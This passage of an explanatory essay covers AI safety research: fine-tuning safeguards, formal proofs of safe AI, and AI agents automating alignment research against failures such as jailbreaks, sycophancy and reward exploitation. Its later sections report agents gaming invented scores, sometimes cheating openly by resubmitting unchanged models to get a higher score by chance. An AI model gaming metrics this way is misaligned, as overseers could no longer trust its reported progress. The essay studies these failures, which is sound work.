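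How well the method works still depends on who controls the model. A company that offers fine-tuning can mix a few dozen of its own examples into a customer's data and make the model begin each answer with a check. With both precautions, the model gave harmful answers to none of the test requests after harmless fine-tuning and to 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, the figures rose to 20.75% and 79.5%, and a developer can't enforce either precaution on an open-weight model. Li and colleagues describe protecting a model without these precautions as an unsolved problem. Solving it at commercial scale would be the clearest sign that early safety training has a deeper effect on a model than the usual kind.

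Other teams add training material about how an AI should behave. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and others, which found that including more text about well-behaved AI systems in pretraining led the model to take far fewer misaligned actions. Between pretraining and post-training, Anthropic has taught models the content of the document that describes their intended behaviour. It reports that this improves how they generalise from later alignment training. These approaches need less new infrastructure than regular checks, but they aim at a model's general character and may do less to stop a user who disguises a harmful request well.

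### Proving that a system is safe

A proof could cover every input, including those a misuser has yet to invent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, with Bengio among them, sets out what this would require:

- **A world model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
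- **A verifier:** a procedure that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

The proof need not promise perfection. It could instead establish that

P(the AI breaks the specification, according to the world model) ≤ ε

for some very small ε. That is the kind of number a safety case needs, but it is only as trustworthy as the world model and the specification behind it.

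Proving that ordinary software is correct now takes much less work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, once took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. One proof shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The specification in this case is exact, because a program either reads memory it shouldn't or it doesn't. The world model is also small, because it only has to describe how a computer runs the program.

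"Harmful help" has no such definition. Even in Li and colleagues' invented world, where they could define harm however they liked, their definition has a gap. It permits questions about the effects of taking two drugs together. With 100 drugs there are 4,950 pairs, and someone who asked about every pair would learn which ones cause heart failure without ever asking a forbidden question. In the real world, a doctor may ask the forbidden question to keep a patient safe. Whether an answer is harmful depends on what the user already knows, wants and can do, so the world model would have to describe people as well as computers.

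A stronger theorem prover can establish that a system meets a specification, but somebody still has to write a specification that captures the harm. Developers could avoid part of this problem with a stricter rule, such as forbidding any mention of certain substances, but the system would then refuse many legitimate users. Developers would still have to prove that a network with billions of weights follows the rule in every language and code.

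Proof is better suited to the software around the model than to the model itself, because the software's requirements can often be stated exactly. One such requirement is "send nothing more after a flag", and proving that the software meets it could rule out errors like the one that let flagged answers continue in Anthropic's first red-teaming programme. A proof could also show that every request passes through the filters and that no ordinary account can switch them off. These proofs would not make the filters better at recognising harm, but attackers would have to defeat the filters rather than bypass them.

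### Handing the research to AI

AI could speed up all of these programmes, and for failures that researchers can already measure, it has started to. Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents devised training methods against ten alignment failures, used five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 for each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and saw its score, then tried again for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

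share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from resisting 40% of jailbreaks to resisting 80% would have closed two thirds of the gap to 100%. The researchers measured each failure on three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives 43%, rather than 63%.

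Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a reward), with 67% for jailbreaks. The jailbreak benchmarks used three kinds of disguise. Such variety seems to matter, because when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

The best automated methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the human researchers' ideas closed just 20% of the gap on deception. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. As a side effect, the models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases,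 by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, including jailbreaks. The test for lost abilities was too imprecise to reject drops of that size.

In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the improved version scored 65% on an audit of the same ten failures. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% score is impressive for so little data, though the released model's training also had to cover everything outside those ten failures.

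All of this depends on having a score to improve. A failure that nobody has defined has no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues list this first among the ways their approach could fail. A new kind of misuse has no benchmark at first, because an agent has nothing to train against until a person recognises that a set of innocent-looking answers is harmful. Some failures may also appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so an agent could make far fewer attempts than it can with 30-minute experiments.

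When people invent a score for a vague goal, agents may improve the score without achieving the goal. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects of this kind at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. It reports that this happened often and that the agents sometimes cheated openly. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy changes, and researchers who read them often came away with the wrong impression. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which is easy to recognise when there is a fixed benchmark to compare against.

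*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce a badly misleading safety case even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. The problem arises when combining many results into one overall estimate of risk, because AI researchers that share the same weights and training data may also share a mistaken assumption. If there is a 5% chance that such an assumption makes every study miss a danger, the risk of missing it is at least 5%, however many more studies the AI researchers add.

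Human researchers also share assumptions, but they produce fewer studies, and outsiders have more time to check them. To test whether automated research can handle failures that nobody has defined in advance, researchers could plant a flaw in a model, give the agents no description of it or benchmark for it, and see whether the agents find it, repair it and correctly report how much of it remains.
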